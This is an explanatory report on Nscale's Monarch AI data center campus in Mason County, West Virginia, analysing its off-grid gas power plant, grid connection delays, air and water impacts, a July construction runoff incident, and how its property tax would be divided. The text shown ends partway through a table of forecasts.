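Most of these reasons no longer apply. The AI campus would make no hydrogen and has no firm plan for carbon storage, and in 2025 Congress limited the hydrogen credit to plants that begin construction before 2028. Fidelis still had the land, the certification, its relationships with officials and access to nearby gas, which the hydrogen plant would also have used. A developer starting in 2026 and planning to use gas engines could have chosen from many more sites, because it would not have needed rock that could hold carbon dioxide.

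### What Nscale was buying

Josh Payne, Nscale's chief executive, explained the purchase by the size of the American market, saying AI infrastructure "needs to be built where demand is". That is a reason to build in the United States, but not specifically in West Virginia, since Nscale also has sites in Texas and North Carolina. Elsewhere in its announcement, Nscale highlighted a more specific attraction, the state-certified microgrid, and described low-cost on-site power as a key bottleneck for AI.

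AIPCorp emphasized Marcellus gas, the pipelines and the 2025 law. It also said the deal "would not have been possible" without Governor Morrisey. Shapiro had used nearly the same words about Senator Manchin three years earlier. Developers have good reason to thank officials whose support they still need, so this praise is weak evidence of why they chose the state.

In April, Shapiro told the television station WSAZ that the company had designed the microgrid to serve AI without raising other people's electricity bills (Hamilton, 2026). That may be a benefit, but it probably wasn't the original motive, since the 2023 announcement presented on-site power as a way to run data centers on carbon-free hydrogen and did not mention bills.

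Speed is a more convincing reason. In March 2026 a company starting from nothing would have had to assemble the land, get permission for a private power supply, find gas and wait its turn for engines. AIPCorp had done or begun all of this. Nscale could in principle have sent the engines to another site, but the land, the certification and the pipeline plan were tied to Monarch. There is no public evidence that Nscale compared Monarch with other sites.

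### How long the grid takes

A developer can usually build the shell of a data center in 18 to 24 months. The average wait for power in the United States is about four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022, according to *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026). In Northern Virginia, part of PJM's territory, the average wait for a 100 MW connection is seven years. Dominion Energy, the utility there, was already warning of waits that long in 2024 (Axios, 2024).

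The wait for a grid connection may be shorter in Mason County. The developer Starwood chose grid power for Tamarack, so it seems to expect to get a very large connection there in reasonable time.

PJM keeps a queue for power plants but not for data centers, although people often call the wait for data centers "the PJM queue". It relies on utilities to report the demand they expect from data centers (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). Power plants wait even longer. According to Quartz (2026), projects that began operating in 2025 had applied more than eight years earlier on average, compared with less than two years in 2008. This delay affects data centers indirectly, because the grid cannot supply many new customers without new plants.

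The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, reports in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) that PJM has forecast peak demand growth of 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. That 30 GW is about seventeen times the peak demand of Monarch's first phase.

Developers who request a grid connection today also can't be sure which rules will apply. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer new services to data centers that share a site with a power plant. One lets a data center start early if it accepts interruptions until the necessary grid upgrades are complete, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026 FERC found that PJM's rules for other large customers appeared unjust or unreasonable, partly because they lacked a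 clear process for applications and studies.

PJM's board wanted large customers to bring their own generating capacity or accept curtailment, or cuts in their supply when power is short (RTO Insider). FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, partly because the curtailment rules intruded on state authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). On November 16, PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

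Miller (2026), who directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that this would slow connections. Even if the review takes only a year, utilities will then have to build any lines and substations it requires.

PJM is also trying to add supply faster. FERC approved its fast-track review for up to ten power projects a year, each at least 250 MW and able to open within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). But a plant that uses it may still open later than Monarch's engines.

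By staying off the grid, Nscale also avoids the uncertainty over these rules. Most of these decisions came too late to influence AIPCorp's engine order in January, but they make it look wiser.

### What a year's delay costs

The Anthropic contract gives a rough idea of what a year's delay would cost. If Anthropic's building opened a year late, Nscale would lose that year's $7.4 billion in revenue only if Anthropic ended the contract or refused to extend it. But any chips Nscale had already bought would lose value while sitting unused. One building's share of the chips would cost about $15.7 billion, so if they last four years, leaving them unused for a year would waste about $3.9 billion. At an illustrative interest rate of 8%, financing them for that year would cost another $1.3 billion.

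Buying gas at the mid-October Appalachian price instead of the Henry Hub price would save that building about $93 million a year. The wasted chip life alone would be worth more than 40 years of those savings. Nscale could reduce the loss by ordering the chips later if it learned of the delay in time.

A year's delay could also cost Anthropic billions of dollars in sales unless its other suppliers filled the gap. Anthropic agreed to pay $7.4 billion a year for the computing and presumably expects to earn more than that from it.

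The revenue from a data center helps explain why developers are willing to build whole power plants. Data centers cost between $10 million and $20 million per megawatt to build, according to figures in EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia*. Monarch's first phase would cost about $17 million per megawatt of computing capacity, excluding chips. Anthropic would pay about $16 million per megawatt each year, so one year's payments would nearly cover the building and its share of the power plant.

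Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* argued that the industry has enough customers and capital but is short of power delivered on time. Nscale, however, is also short of capital. A private power plant increases the amount Nscale must raise before the campus can open, and it saves no time if the financing arrives late.

### Where else companies are planning such plants

In August 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF was tracking 99 proposed gas plants at data center sites, with a combined capacity of 126 GW. The plants were planned for 22 states, with more than a third in Texas (Day and Chediak, 2026, *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*). The article gave no figure for West Virginia. Monarch's first phase would equal less than 2% of the national capacity total, and the full 8 GW campus about 6%.

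Other counts use different definitions but also put Texas first. The Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group, found that 32 of 74 large gas plants planned for data centers were in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) puts planned capacity nationwide at 189 GW.

Companies will probably build only some of BloombergNEF's 126 GW. Michael Thomas, the founder of Cleanview, estimates that about 30% of proposed US gas projects have historically started operating, according to Human Progress' *US data centers are driving a surge in gas-fired power projects*. At that rate, about 38 GW would open. In March, data centers worldwide were running only 2 GW of on-site gas generation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). No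 state has a long record of running such plants, so West Virginia's lack of one is less of a disadvantage than it might seem.

The table compares West Virginia with four rivals. The last column gives straight-line distances from a site in each state to Ashburn, Virginia, a major meeting point for internet networks.

| State | Gas supply | Approval for a private gas plant | Local control | Distance to Ashburn |
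|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | Large shale output | State certification, with no PSC case | No zoning or noise rules in a certified district | 250 miles (Monarch) |
| Ohio | Smaller shale output, with more nearby | State siting board; a 2025 law lets large customers supply themselves | Local zoning of data center buildings | 300 miles (Pike County) |
| Pennsylvania | Second-largest producer among the states | No state certificate of need | Municipal zoning | 190 miles (Shippingport) |
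| Texas | Largest producer | No state certificate of need | Cities can zone; counties mostly cannot | 1,500 miles (Pecos County) |
| Virginia | Little of its own | Utility commission approval for most large plants | Strong county zoning | In the state |

Virginia is the weakest of the five for a plant like Monarch's, but it remains the largest market for data centers. S&P Global (2026) reports a forecast that data centers will use 16.6 GW in Virginia in 2026, compared with 13.5 GW in Texas. Many customers evidently still think an established location is worth waiting for.

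Distance matters less for AI because a chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds to begin its answer. A signal travels 250 miles through fiber in about two milliseconds, and the round trip to Ashburn should take less than ten even on a winding route. The delay from West Texas would be longer but still tolerable, which is one reason remote places can compete for these projects.

Taxes probably matter little in choosing among the five states, because all of them had tax breaks for data centers in 2025. But a state that taxed chips in full would have trouble competing. A 6% sales tax on the first phase's $47 billion of chips would be $2.8 billion, ten times the yearly fuel saving from cheap Appalachian gas.

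The evidence on permit times does not clearly favor West Virginia either. Nscale's subsidiary applied for its air permit on April 20, and the DEP apparently had not issued a final one by early December, more than seven months later. The Shippingport project in Pennsylvania was also still waiting for its permit. Federal law sets many of the requirements, and a developer would face those in any state.

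Ohio is perhaps the closest rival. OpenAI has agreed to use a data center in Pike County, about 50 miles west of Monarch, and the developer plans 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation for it, according to Latitude Media's *The problem with the US gas bonanza for data centers* (2026). S&P Global reported that the pipeline company Williams has finished the first phase of a line that will supply several gas plants for Ohio data centers. Developers there have thus attracted a leading AI company and begun building the gas supply without West Virginia's law.

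### Would Texas have been better?

Texas has plenty of gas, pipelines, open land and tax incentives, as well as 296 operating data centers, according to Argus Media. Gas in West Texas has at times been even cheaper than in Appalachia, and producers have paid buyers to take it when pipelines were full.

Texas's grid has become harder to join. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving data centers until they had audited every project in the connection process. Requests for new power had reached 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centers, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 2025 state law had already imposed disclosure and curtailment requirements on customers of 75 MW or more, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

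*Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that the Texas pause on data center approvals covers connections to the state's main grid. It seems not to apply to a plant with no grid connection, like Monarch's. The pause gives developers in Texas another reason to generate their own power, but not necessarily a reason to move to West Virginia. It also came more than four months after Nscale agreed to buy Monarch, so it played no part in that decision.

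Microsoft withdrew from Monarch, but Chevron is building a gas plant for a Microsoft data center in West Texas, Day and Chediak reported. Microsoft evidently accepts on-site gas power, so its reasons for leaving Monarch probably had more to do with Nscale, the site or the terms.

### How much does the law explain?

The 2025 law came too late to attract Fidelis, though the 2022 microgrid program may have helped. The newer law mattered once the plan changed to natural gas, but how much depends on who uses the electricity. A company that generates power only for its own computers can reasonably argue that it is not a utility and does not need a utility's approvals. But AIPCorp said the law let Monarch sell power to "AI Factories and other industrial customers", which would put it in direct competition with regulated utilities. A long lease like the one planned for Microsoft could also have looked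 like selling electricity to a tenant. Nscale now plans to own the chips and sell computing to Anthropic, so it may need the law's exemption less than AIPCorp expected to.

Supporters of the law can reply that it removed a serious risk from local opposition. In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, Texas, paused data center construction after hours of hostile testimony, according to Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026). The city of San Marcos later banned data centers, though The Texas Tribune reported that several counties had dropped their own pauses after legal threats and other challenges. A West Virginia county cannot impose such a pause on a certified project, and opponents cannot use a PSC case to delay the power plant.

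Even a small reduction in risk is worth a lot at this scale. If the law lowered the chance of a one-year delay by ten percentage points, the reduction in wasted chip life alone would be worth about $390 million for Anthropic's building, or more than four years of its savings on gas. Lenders might value the protection even more, because they would share the losses if a project failed but not the profits if it did very well.

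The initial risk of a local veto in Mason County was probably low, though. The head of the county development authority had welcomed the project in 2023, and most counties in the state had no zoning. The protection may matter more for the later phases, when Nscale would want to add thousands more engines near people who had already lived beside the first 864.

A federal bill, the DATA Act, could make state laws like West Virginia's more useful. It would exempt some off-grid power suppliers from federal reliability rules but leave it to the states to authorize them, according to McGuireWoods' *2026 Regulatory Outlook*.

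The law probably made Monarch easier to sell and to finance, but West Virginia would have been a plausible place for a gas-powered data center even without some of the law's provisions. For example, the state could have allowed private gas plants and still let counties set noise limits. Rival projects in Ohio and Pennsylvania suggest that developers will accept some local control when a site offers gas and quick access to power.

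### What the site lacks

Mason County has only about 25,000 people. In 2023 Fidelis expected its hydrogen project to need 4,200 construction workers, equal to a sixth of the county's population, and Monarch would probably also have to bring in many of its workers. The area has people with experience at large power plants, which should help Nscale run the engines. Data center technicians will be harder to find. Delegate Jim Butler, a Republican from the county, told Hamilton that high school programs were preparing students for the jobs, but the students will have little experience when the first building opens.

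Much of West Virginia is too steep for a campus of this kind. Monarch lies on flat land by the river, which makes the site valuable within the state but difficult to copy. Flat land is easier to find in West Texas, where Amazon is developing an 8,000-acre site, more than three times the size of the whole Monarch campus.

West Virginia's lack of an existing data center industry could matter most after the first contracts end. A data center near Ashburn can look for new tenants among the many cloud companies that already have equipment nearby. Monarch would be farther from those customers and would have no grid connection to back up its engines. If AI companies no longer wanted the campus, Nscale would have fewer alternatives and might have to lower its prices or pay for a grid connection.

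## What would the campus do to the air and water?

Monarch's first phase could release up to 11 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, along with about 620 tons of hazardous air pollutants, nearly half of it formaldehyde. Per unit of electricity, it would release about half as much greenhouse gas as a coal plant, but about 55% more than an efficient gas plant. The cooling system should need little water. The clearest harm so far came in July 2026, when muddy water from construction ran onto neighboring residential properties.

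### What the engines could release

An applicant for an air permit must estimate the plant's potential to emit, the most pollution it could release in a year under its permit limits. The table gives the estimates for Monarch in short tons (2,000 pounds). Most come from measuredai's account of the application, but the formaldehyde figure comes from the DEP's preliminary review, as reported by Meadows.

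| Pollutant | Tons per year | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 1,044 | Reduces the oxygen that blood can carry |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 620 | Cancer and other serious illnesses, depending on the compound |
| Formaldehyde (part of the 620) | 299 | Irritates the eyes and airways, and can cause cancer |
| Nitrogen oxides | 506 | Irritate the lungs and help form smog |
| Volatile organic compounds | 383 or 899 | Help form smog |
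| Sulfur dioxide | 48 | Irritates the airways |
| Fine particles | 39 | Lodge deep in the lungs, and can trigger heart and asthma attacks |
| Greenhouse gases | 11 million | Warm the climate |

Some of these rows overlap because formaldehyde is a volatile organic compound. The application gives two totals for volatile organic compounds, and federal review uses the higher one.

Nitrogen oxides form when the heat in an engine's cylinders makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Carbon monoxide and formaldehyde come from incompletely burned fuel. The figures in the table already assume that the exhaust treatment works as promised. If it removes 98% of the nitrogen oxides, a drop to 96% would double the engines' nitrogen oxide emissions, because the share that escapes would rise from 2% to 4%. A drop from 95% to 90% would double formaldehyde emissions.

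Heat and traces of engine oil gradually damage catalysts, and Nscale would have 864 sets to maintain. Meadows, whose column broadly favors data centers, wrote that the state should explain how it will check that the plant stays within its limits.

The formaldehyde is largely a result of choosing engines rather than turbines. Combined-cycle turbines generating the same electricity would release about 40 tons of formaldehyde a year even without a catalyst, according to a rough calculation from the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) standard emission factors.

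The yearly totals do not show how much pollution would reach the neighbors. A coal plant usually has one or two very tall stacks, which spread its exhaust over a wide area. Monarch's exhaust would leave through hundreds of small stacks just above the roofs, so it would thin out less before reaching nearby homes. Computer models of wind and terrain can estimate the concentrations there, and the DEP must consider this modeling before issuing a permit.

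### How much of the greenhouse gas is methane?

The application assumes that each engine runs 8,725 hours a year. If all 2,160 megawatts ran for that long, the plant would generate about 18.8 million megawatt-hours a year. The 11 million tons of greenhouse gases would then come to about 1,170 pounds per megawatt-hour, with each gas counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

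By rough estimates, a combined-cycle gas plant releases about 750 pounds per megawatt-hour and a typical coal plant about 2,200.

Carbon dioxide probably accounts for about 980 of Monarch's 1,170 pounds per megawatt-hour. Burning a million Btu of gas produces about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide, and the earlier fuel estimate assumed that the engines burn 8,400 Btu per kilowatt-hour. Most of the other 190 pounds is probably methane, the main component of natural gas, that passes through the engines unburned. Some gas gets into narrow gaps around the piston where the flame cannot reach it, and ordinary catalysts remove little of this methane.

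Over a century, a pound of methane warms the climate about as much as 28 pounds of carbon dioxide. The extra 190 pounds would therefore come from about 7 pounds of methane, or 2% of the fuel. The true share could be from 1% to 3%, because the 11 million tons is a rounded figure and the engines may use more or less fuel than assumed.

Methane breaks down in the air much faster than carbon dioxide, so it matters more over shorter periods. Over 20 years, it has about 80 times the warming effect of the same weight of carbon dioxide. Using that value would raise Monarch's figure to roughly 1,500 pounds per megawatt-hour. Gas that leaks from wells and pipelines before reaching the plant would add to this, but the permit figures do not include it.

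### Do the permit figures overstate the pollution?

In July 2026, Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues estimated in *The Power Behind AI* that Monarch could emit 45.9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, almost as much as New York City. Their report for the Environmental Integrity Project ranked Monarch second among 74 gas plants planned for data centers, behind one in Ohio. They took emissions from permit documents for some plants and made their own estimates for others, including Monarch.

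The estimate of 45.9 million tons evidently covers the full 8 GW campus. It is reasonable for a campus of that size, since scaling up the application's figure gives about 41 million tons. But it is about four times the figure for the first phase, the only part Nscale has applied to build.

The Sierra Club's November report, *Artificial Intelligence, Real Pollution*, listed Monarch among the 12 highest-emitting data center projects with on-site gas plants. The report rightly used the first-phase application and mentioned the possible expansion in a note. Together, the 12 projects could release nearly 180 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, of which Monarch's 11 million tons would be about 6%.

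The same report estimated emissions for two other groups, data centers on the public grid and all the remaining ones with on-site gas. It concluded that US power-sector emissions could return to their 2011 level by 2030. That conclusion is weaker than the figures for Monarch, because it seems to depend on developers finishing nearly all the on-site plants they have proposed. Michael Thomas of Cleanview estimates that about 30% of proposed gas projects have opened in the past. At that rate, the increase would be much smaller. The Sierra Club also took its data on these plants from the Environmental Integrity Project, so the two reports are not independent.

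Meadows objected to ranking Monarch by its potential emissions before it begins operating. Nicholas Preservati, now director of the West Virginia Office of Energy, said its maximum emissions were similar to those of existing power plants, and in some cases lower.

Monarch would release less than the ceiling. To reach it, all 864 engines would have to run at full power with only 35 hours off each year, which leaves little time for maintenance. The site needs only 720 engines at peak demand. Greenhouse gas emissions would be about 9.2 million tons a year if demand stayed at its peak, or about 7.8 million if it averaged 85% of the peak.

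Once the first phase is full, Monarch's actual emissions would probably be 70% to 85% of the ceiling. The gap is wider for most power plants, partly because grid operators can turn to cheaper plants elsewhere. Monarch would have no such alternative, and its owner would want to run the expensive chips for as many hours as possible.

Preservati's comparison is fair for some pollutants, such as nitrogen oxides. Monarch's permit figures work out to about 0.05 pounds of them per megawatt-hour, and coal plants commonly release more than ten times as much. The comparison is less reassuring for formaldehyde, because large boilers and turbines release relatively little of it. Monarch's emissions would also add to those of the coal plants nearby.

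### Why Monarch is a major source

Monarch qualifies as a major source under two parts of federal air law. For hazardous pollutants, the threshold is 10 tons a year of any one compound or 25 tons a year of all of them combined. Monarch's potential formaldehyde emissions are about 30 times the 10-ton threshold. Nscale could not avoid major-source status by accepting a slightly lower cap on emissions, because fewer than 30 of the engines running all year would emit 10 tons.

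Major-source status brings stricter federal standards for the engines. New engines of this type at a major source must either cut carbon monoxide by at least 93% or meet a limit on formaldehyde. Carbon monoxide is a stand-in for formaldehyde because a catalyst that removes it usually removes formaldehyde too. The 98% reduction in the application would meet the 93% requirement.

The second part of the law covers common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide. A plant like Monarch becomes a major source if it could release 250 tons a year of any of them. It then has to go through a review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, which aims to keep clean air from getting much worse. The main steps are:

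1. The DEP checks that the application is complete. Morgan King of the West Virginia Citizen Action Group, which has raised concerns about the plant, told Ross that the agency then has 90 days to decide whether to issue a draft permit.
2. The DEP decides what counts as the "best available control technology" for each pollutant, taking cost into account.
3. The applicant models how the pollution would spread. The DEP checks whether the plant, together with other sources, would break federal air-quality limits or use up too much of the increase that the law allows in clean areas.
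4. The DEP publishes its preliminary decision and a draft permit. The public and the EPA usually have 30 days to comment.
5. The DEP responds to the comments and makes a final decision.

A smaller plant would face considerably less review. In a presentation about the Ridgeline project, WVDEP said that its review of minor sources does not address greenhouse gases or require a study of the combined effect of nearby sources. A combined study is particularly useful in Mason County, which has the Mountaineer coal plant and is across the river from the Gavin plant.

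Even in a major-source review, the DEP generally looks only for the best controls on the kind of plant a company has proposed, so it is unlikely to make Nscale replace its engines with more efficient turbines.

### Has the DEP issued the permit?

The DEP does not appear to have issued the air permit by early December 2026. The agency removes projects from *NSR Permit Applications*, its list of applications under review, after issuing their permits, and Monarch was still on the list in late November. The entry showed no comment deadline, which suggests that the formal comment period had not begun, though the entry may have been incomplete.

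The Maidsville gas plant gives some idea of how long the remaining steps could take. WVDEP opened the comment period on that plant's draft permit on October 1, 2021, closed it a month later, and signed its *Final Determination for R14-0038* (2022) on January 5, about three months after the comment period opened. At the same pace, a comment period that opened in December 2026 would lead to a decision in about March 2027. Nscale would then have less than a year to get the first engines running for Anthropic, and an appeal could take up some of that time.

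Nscale generally cannot install the engines or pour their foundations until it has the permit, but it can clear and level the land. Since 2025 the EPA has also moved to let developers start earlier on structures that emit nothing, so Nscale can probably build at least part of the data center buildings while it waits.

The state approved earthwork for an 80.8-acre power plant pad in March, a month before Nscale's subsidiary applied for the air permit, according to measuredai. The DEP can still refuse to permit the engines or require a different layout, in which case Nscale would pay for the wasted work. Neighbors have already had to live with dust and runoff from the site, although the plant does not yet have permission to operate.

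### Where the cooling water would come from

Cleanview's profile of the campus says that its cooling water would come from the Ohio River. Nscale promises closed-loop cooling that uses no drinking water. Both can be true, because untreated river water is not drinking water, but neither statement specifies how much water the site would take.

The design in the permit application suggests that the campus would take little water. Water would carry heat from the chips to outdoor coolers, where fans would blow air across sealed pipes, much as in a car radiator. The water would then return to the chips. Nscale would fill the loops once and occasionally replace any water that leaked. The gas engines would have dry radiators that work the same way.

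Many data centers use cooling towers instead, which remove heat by evaporating some of their water. If Monarch cooled 1.38 GW of computing that way, it would evaporate roughly 13 million gallons a day. Avoiding this greatly benefits the river and the local water system. But dry coolers need more electricity, especially on hot days, so the engines have to burn more gas.

Cleanview's profile could list river water because the loops need it for filling, or the listing could be left over from an earlier design. Fidelis advertised "industrial water access" when it launched the project, measuredai noted. The withdrawal reports that large water users must file with the DEP will be the best evidence of the site's water use.

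Nscale's promise also covers only cooling. Workers will need water for drinking and washing, and a larger workforce could increase demand in nearby towns. The county has studied doubling the capacity of its Lakin water treatment plant, which could be useful even if none of the water cools computers.

### The July flood

Neighbors complained about dust, flooding and failing silt fences in late April and May 2026, soon after crews began clearing the land. A state inspector who visited on May 5 recorded "large dust clouds", according to measuredai. Later flooding, after heavy rain on July 11, led to an enforcement order.

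Bare, compacted soil absorbs far less rain than farmland with plants on it, and the runoff carries mud. One inch of rain on the first phase's 1,100 acres is about 30 million gallons. Builders therefore have to install barriers and ponds that slow the runoff and let the mud settle before the water leaves the site.

On July 11, water built up behind the controls along the site's southern edge and overwhelmed them, sending muddy water onto neighboring residential properties. Inspectors later found more problems elsewhere on the site, including one area where crews had started moving earth before installing the required controls, according to WVDEP.

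On July 14, the DEP ordered repairs and stronger controls. It also stopped earthwork in the area where crews had started too early, until inspectors confirmed that the controls were in place. Work could continue on the rest of the site. The company told the DEP that it was cleaning up and repairing the affected properties at no cost to the owners.

Starting work without the controls is the more worrying of the two violations, because it was either a choice or a serious failure of supervision. An unusually heavy storm can overwhelm even controls installed in good faith. The DEP acted quickly, but only after water had reached people's homes or yards, and its announcement did not mention a fine.

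Once construction ends, grass will hold the remaining soil in place, but rain will run off the roofs and pavement. The campus will need permanent ponds and drains large enough for that runoff. Later phases would expose more soil and add more roofs.

### Nearby drinking water

The site lies inside two drinking-water protection areas, according to measuredai, one for the wells of the Point Pleasant Water Works and one for the Crab Creek source of the Mason County Public Service District. States map these areas to show where a spill could reach a water supply. The designation does not by itself prevent construction.

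The nearest surface water is about 295 feet from the southern power plant pad. It drains toward the Ohio River through a watershed that the DEP classifies as impaired, meaning it fails at least one water-quality standard. Mud from the site could degrade the watershed further by clouding the water and smothering the streambed.

Mud is less of a threat to wells, because the ground filters most of it out. Once the campus opens, a spill of diesel, engine oil or coolant would be a greater danger to wells. Outdoor cooling loops often contain antifreeze and chemicals that prevent rust, so even a system that uses very little water can pollute groundwater if it leaks. Double-walled tanks, leak detectors and paved areas that catch spills would reduce the risk considerably.

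### Noise

Nobody can measure the plant's noise yet, and Nscale does not appear to have published a noise forecast. Ross reported that company officials say earthen berms, trees and systems inside the buildings will shield nearby homes from it.

Loudness would rise much more slowly than the number of engines. At the same distance, 720 identical engines would be about 29 decibels louder than one, which most people would hear as roughly seven times as loud. But the engines would be spread over a large area, so residents would mostly hear the ones nearest their house. The cooler fans would add to the noise and would run hardest in hot weather, when people are likely to have their windows open.

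Mufflers and solid walls around the engines would probably reduce the noise more than berms and trees would. A berm can block sound if it is high enough to hide the source, but the low rumble of exhaust bends over it fairly easily. Trees do little unless they form a deep, dense belt. The engines would also run all night, when the area is otherwise quietest, so residents would learn much more from a forecast of nighttime noise at the nearest homes than from a promise of landscaping.

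## Who would gain and who would pay?

About 60% of Monarch's property tax would stay in Mason County, and most of that would go to the schools. Nscale expects the local share to reach $105 million a year and the first phase to support nearly 700 permanent jobs. Both forecasts assume that Nscale finishes the first phase, but only one of the three buildings has a customer. The tax also depends on how the state values the power plant.

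### How the state would tax the campus

County assessors value most property in West Virginia, but under the 2025 law the Board of Public Works values certified data centers. The board, made up of the governor and other senior state officials, also values utilities. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §11-6N* requires the owners of a high-impact data center and of any microgrid plant that supplies it to report their property to the board by May 1 each year. In September 2026 the state announced that it had certified Monarch as a high-impact data center, Coyne reported, so these rules apply to the campus.

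West Virginia taxes property on 60% of its market value. *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026), an analysis for the state treasurer, used a total tax rate of about 2.4% in Berkeley County and 2.5% in Putnam County. At 2.4%, the owner of a $1 billion building would owe $14.4 million a year.

The tax on computers is much lower, because the state values them at 5% of their original cost. It would be only $720,000 on a billion dollars' worth of servers, and about $34 million on the $47 billion of chips planned for Monarch's first phase. Ohio and Pennsylvania exempt such equipment. Virginia taxes it heavily at first, then lowers the assessed value to 5% by the sixth year.

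*West Virginia Code §11-6J-3* also applies the 5% rule to other movable property "directly used in a high-technology business". In 2025 the state's Office of Tax Appeals sided with a cryptocurrency company after an assessor denied it this treatment (Bloomberg Tax, *West Virginia Tax Appeals Reverses Property Tax Ruling on Cryptocurrency Mining*, 2025). It is less clear whether gas engines qualify, because they power the computers but do no computing. At typical construction costs, Monarch's first power plant would be worth $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Taxing its full value instead of 5% of that value would raise roughly $45 million to $60 million more a year.

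The law also bans two common arrangements for large projects. One is a payment in lieu of taxes, in which a developer negotiates a fixed payment, usually smaller than the ordinary tax. The other is tax increment financing, in which a local government borrows for roads or pipes and repays the debt from the new tax revenue. The bans stop Mason County from giving away its revenue, but also from borrowing against it in this way. Monarch's older microgrid status exempts it from a separate ban on negotiated payments for the power plant. But the ban in the tax article probably still covers the plant, because it applies to any microgrid that supplies a certified data center and overrides the rest of the code.

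### Where $100 million would go

West Virginia property tax includes regular levies, which elected officials set each year, and excess and bond levies, which need voters' approval. The state formula divides only the "tax increment", the regular levy on the value that the data center adds to the land. Half goes to a fund for cutting the state income tax, 30% goes to the host county, and 10% is shared among all 55 counties according to population. A grant fund for infrastructure and a fund for the electric grid each get 5%.

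The table shows how $100 million of property tax would be distributed. The Mason County shares come from the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *County-by-County Tax Distribution*. The column for ordinary property divides the regular levy according to statewide averages in Muchow's analysis.

| Recipient | Ordinary property in Mason County | Data center in Mason County | Data center in a county with no excess or bond levies |
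|---|---|---|---|
| Schools, from excess and bond levies | $38.8 million | $38.8 million | $0 |
| Schools, from the regular levy | $33.7 million | $0 | $0 |
| County government, from excess and bond levies | $3.8 million | $3.8 million | $0 |
| County government, from the regular levy or the 30% share | $23.2 million | $17.2 million | $30 million |
| Income-tax reduction | $0 | $28.7 million | $50 million |
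| All 55 counties | $0 | $5.7 million | $10 million |
| Infrastructure grants and grid fund | $0 | $5.7 million | $10 million |
| State's own levy | $0.5 million | $0 | $0 |

WKMS reported that 70% of all the tax revenue goes to the state, as did Schulz in *Treasurer Hopes New Analysis Dispels Confusion Around Data Center Tax Revenue*. The figure comes from subtracting the host county's 30% from the whole, but that 30% applies only to the increment, which in Mason County is 57.4% of the tax bill. About 40% of the bill would therefore leave the county, and some of that would go to other counties instead of the state.

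The 70% figure is close to correct for places like Tucker County, which has no excess or bond levies. There, 70% of the bill would leave the county, though 10% of the bill would go into the fund for all 55 counties.

The law is less clear about bond levies. *Five Ways HB 2014 Harms Communities, Local Governments, and Schools* (Allen, Bastress and O'Leary, 2025) concluded that the state would take the bond revenue from a data center's added value, while Muchow assumed the schools would keep it. The law defines the increment as regular levies only, which supports Muchow. But the law's instructions for dividing the money never assign the bond revenue to anyone, so the legislature should probably correct those instructions.

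### What the split means for schools

Mason County's schools would get their data center money through the excess levy, so they depend on voters to renew it. Before the November 3 vote, State Treasurer Larry Pack said renewal would be worth about $90 million a year to the schools (Jenkins, 2026, *Mason County Schools excess levy election now has annual $90 million consequence*). That estimate covers both Monarch and Tamarack. Meadows noted that voters renewed the levy. A school excess levy can last at most five years, so voters will have to decide again by about 2031. If they reject it, the schools will lose this revenue and Nscale's tax bill will fall by more than a third.

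The schools would lose all the regular levy on the data center's added value, but under the ordinary rules they might not have kept most of it. West Virginia calculates what each district needs, subtracts 85% of the district's regular property tax, and pays the rest as state aid. Extra regular tax therefore mostly replaces state aid until that aid reaches zero, after which the district keeps all of any further increase.

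Allen and colleagues illustrated this with a hypothetical $2 billion data center in Tucker County. They found that the formula would divert $9.3 million from the schools, leaving them $1.9 million ($1,914 per pupil) worse off after state aid. But they taxed the whole $2 billion at full value. If servers made up 60% of the cost, as in the project Muchow studied in Berkeley County, the diverted school tax would be about $4 million, and state aid would make up nearly all of it.

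The same paper also warns of a more serious problem for Mason County. The formula redirects the school tax without changing its rate, so the state could still count the money as local revenue when it calculates aid. For Monarch, that could be around $50 million a year, probably enough to eliminate the county's state aid. The schools would still gain overall from the excess levy, but by much less than Nscale and the Treasury suggest. As of April 2026, the tax article contained no protection against this loss of aid.

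Allen and colleagues also argue that the formula is unconstitutional. The state constitution limits the state's own property tax to one cent per $100 of value, and they say redirecting local taxes gets around that limit. If a court agreed, more of Monarch's tax would presumably go to the schools and the county.

### What Ernst & Young forecast

Nscale commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to study Monarch's economic effects and published the results in August 2026. Ernst & Young forecast more than 6,000 jobs over two years, then nearly 700 permanent jobs after the first phase is complete (Nscale, 2026). It estimated annual tax revenue at $105 million, of which $87 million would go to schools, $13 million to county government, and $5 million to emergency services.

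Nscale's forecasts have varied a good deal.

| Date in 2026 | Annual tax | Schools' share | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (Daniel Shapiro) | More than $150 million for the county | Not given | 700 |
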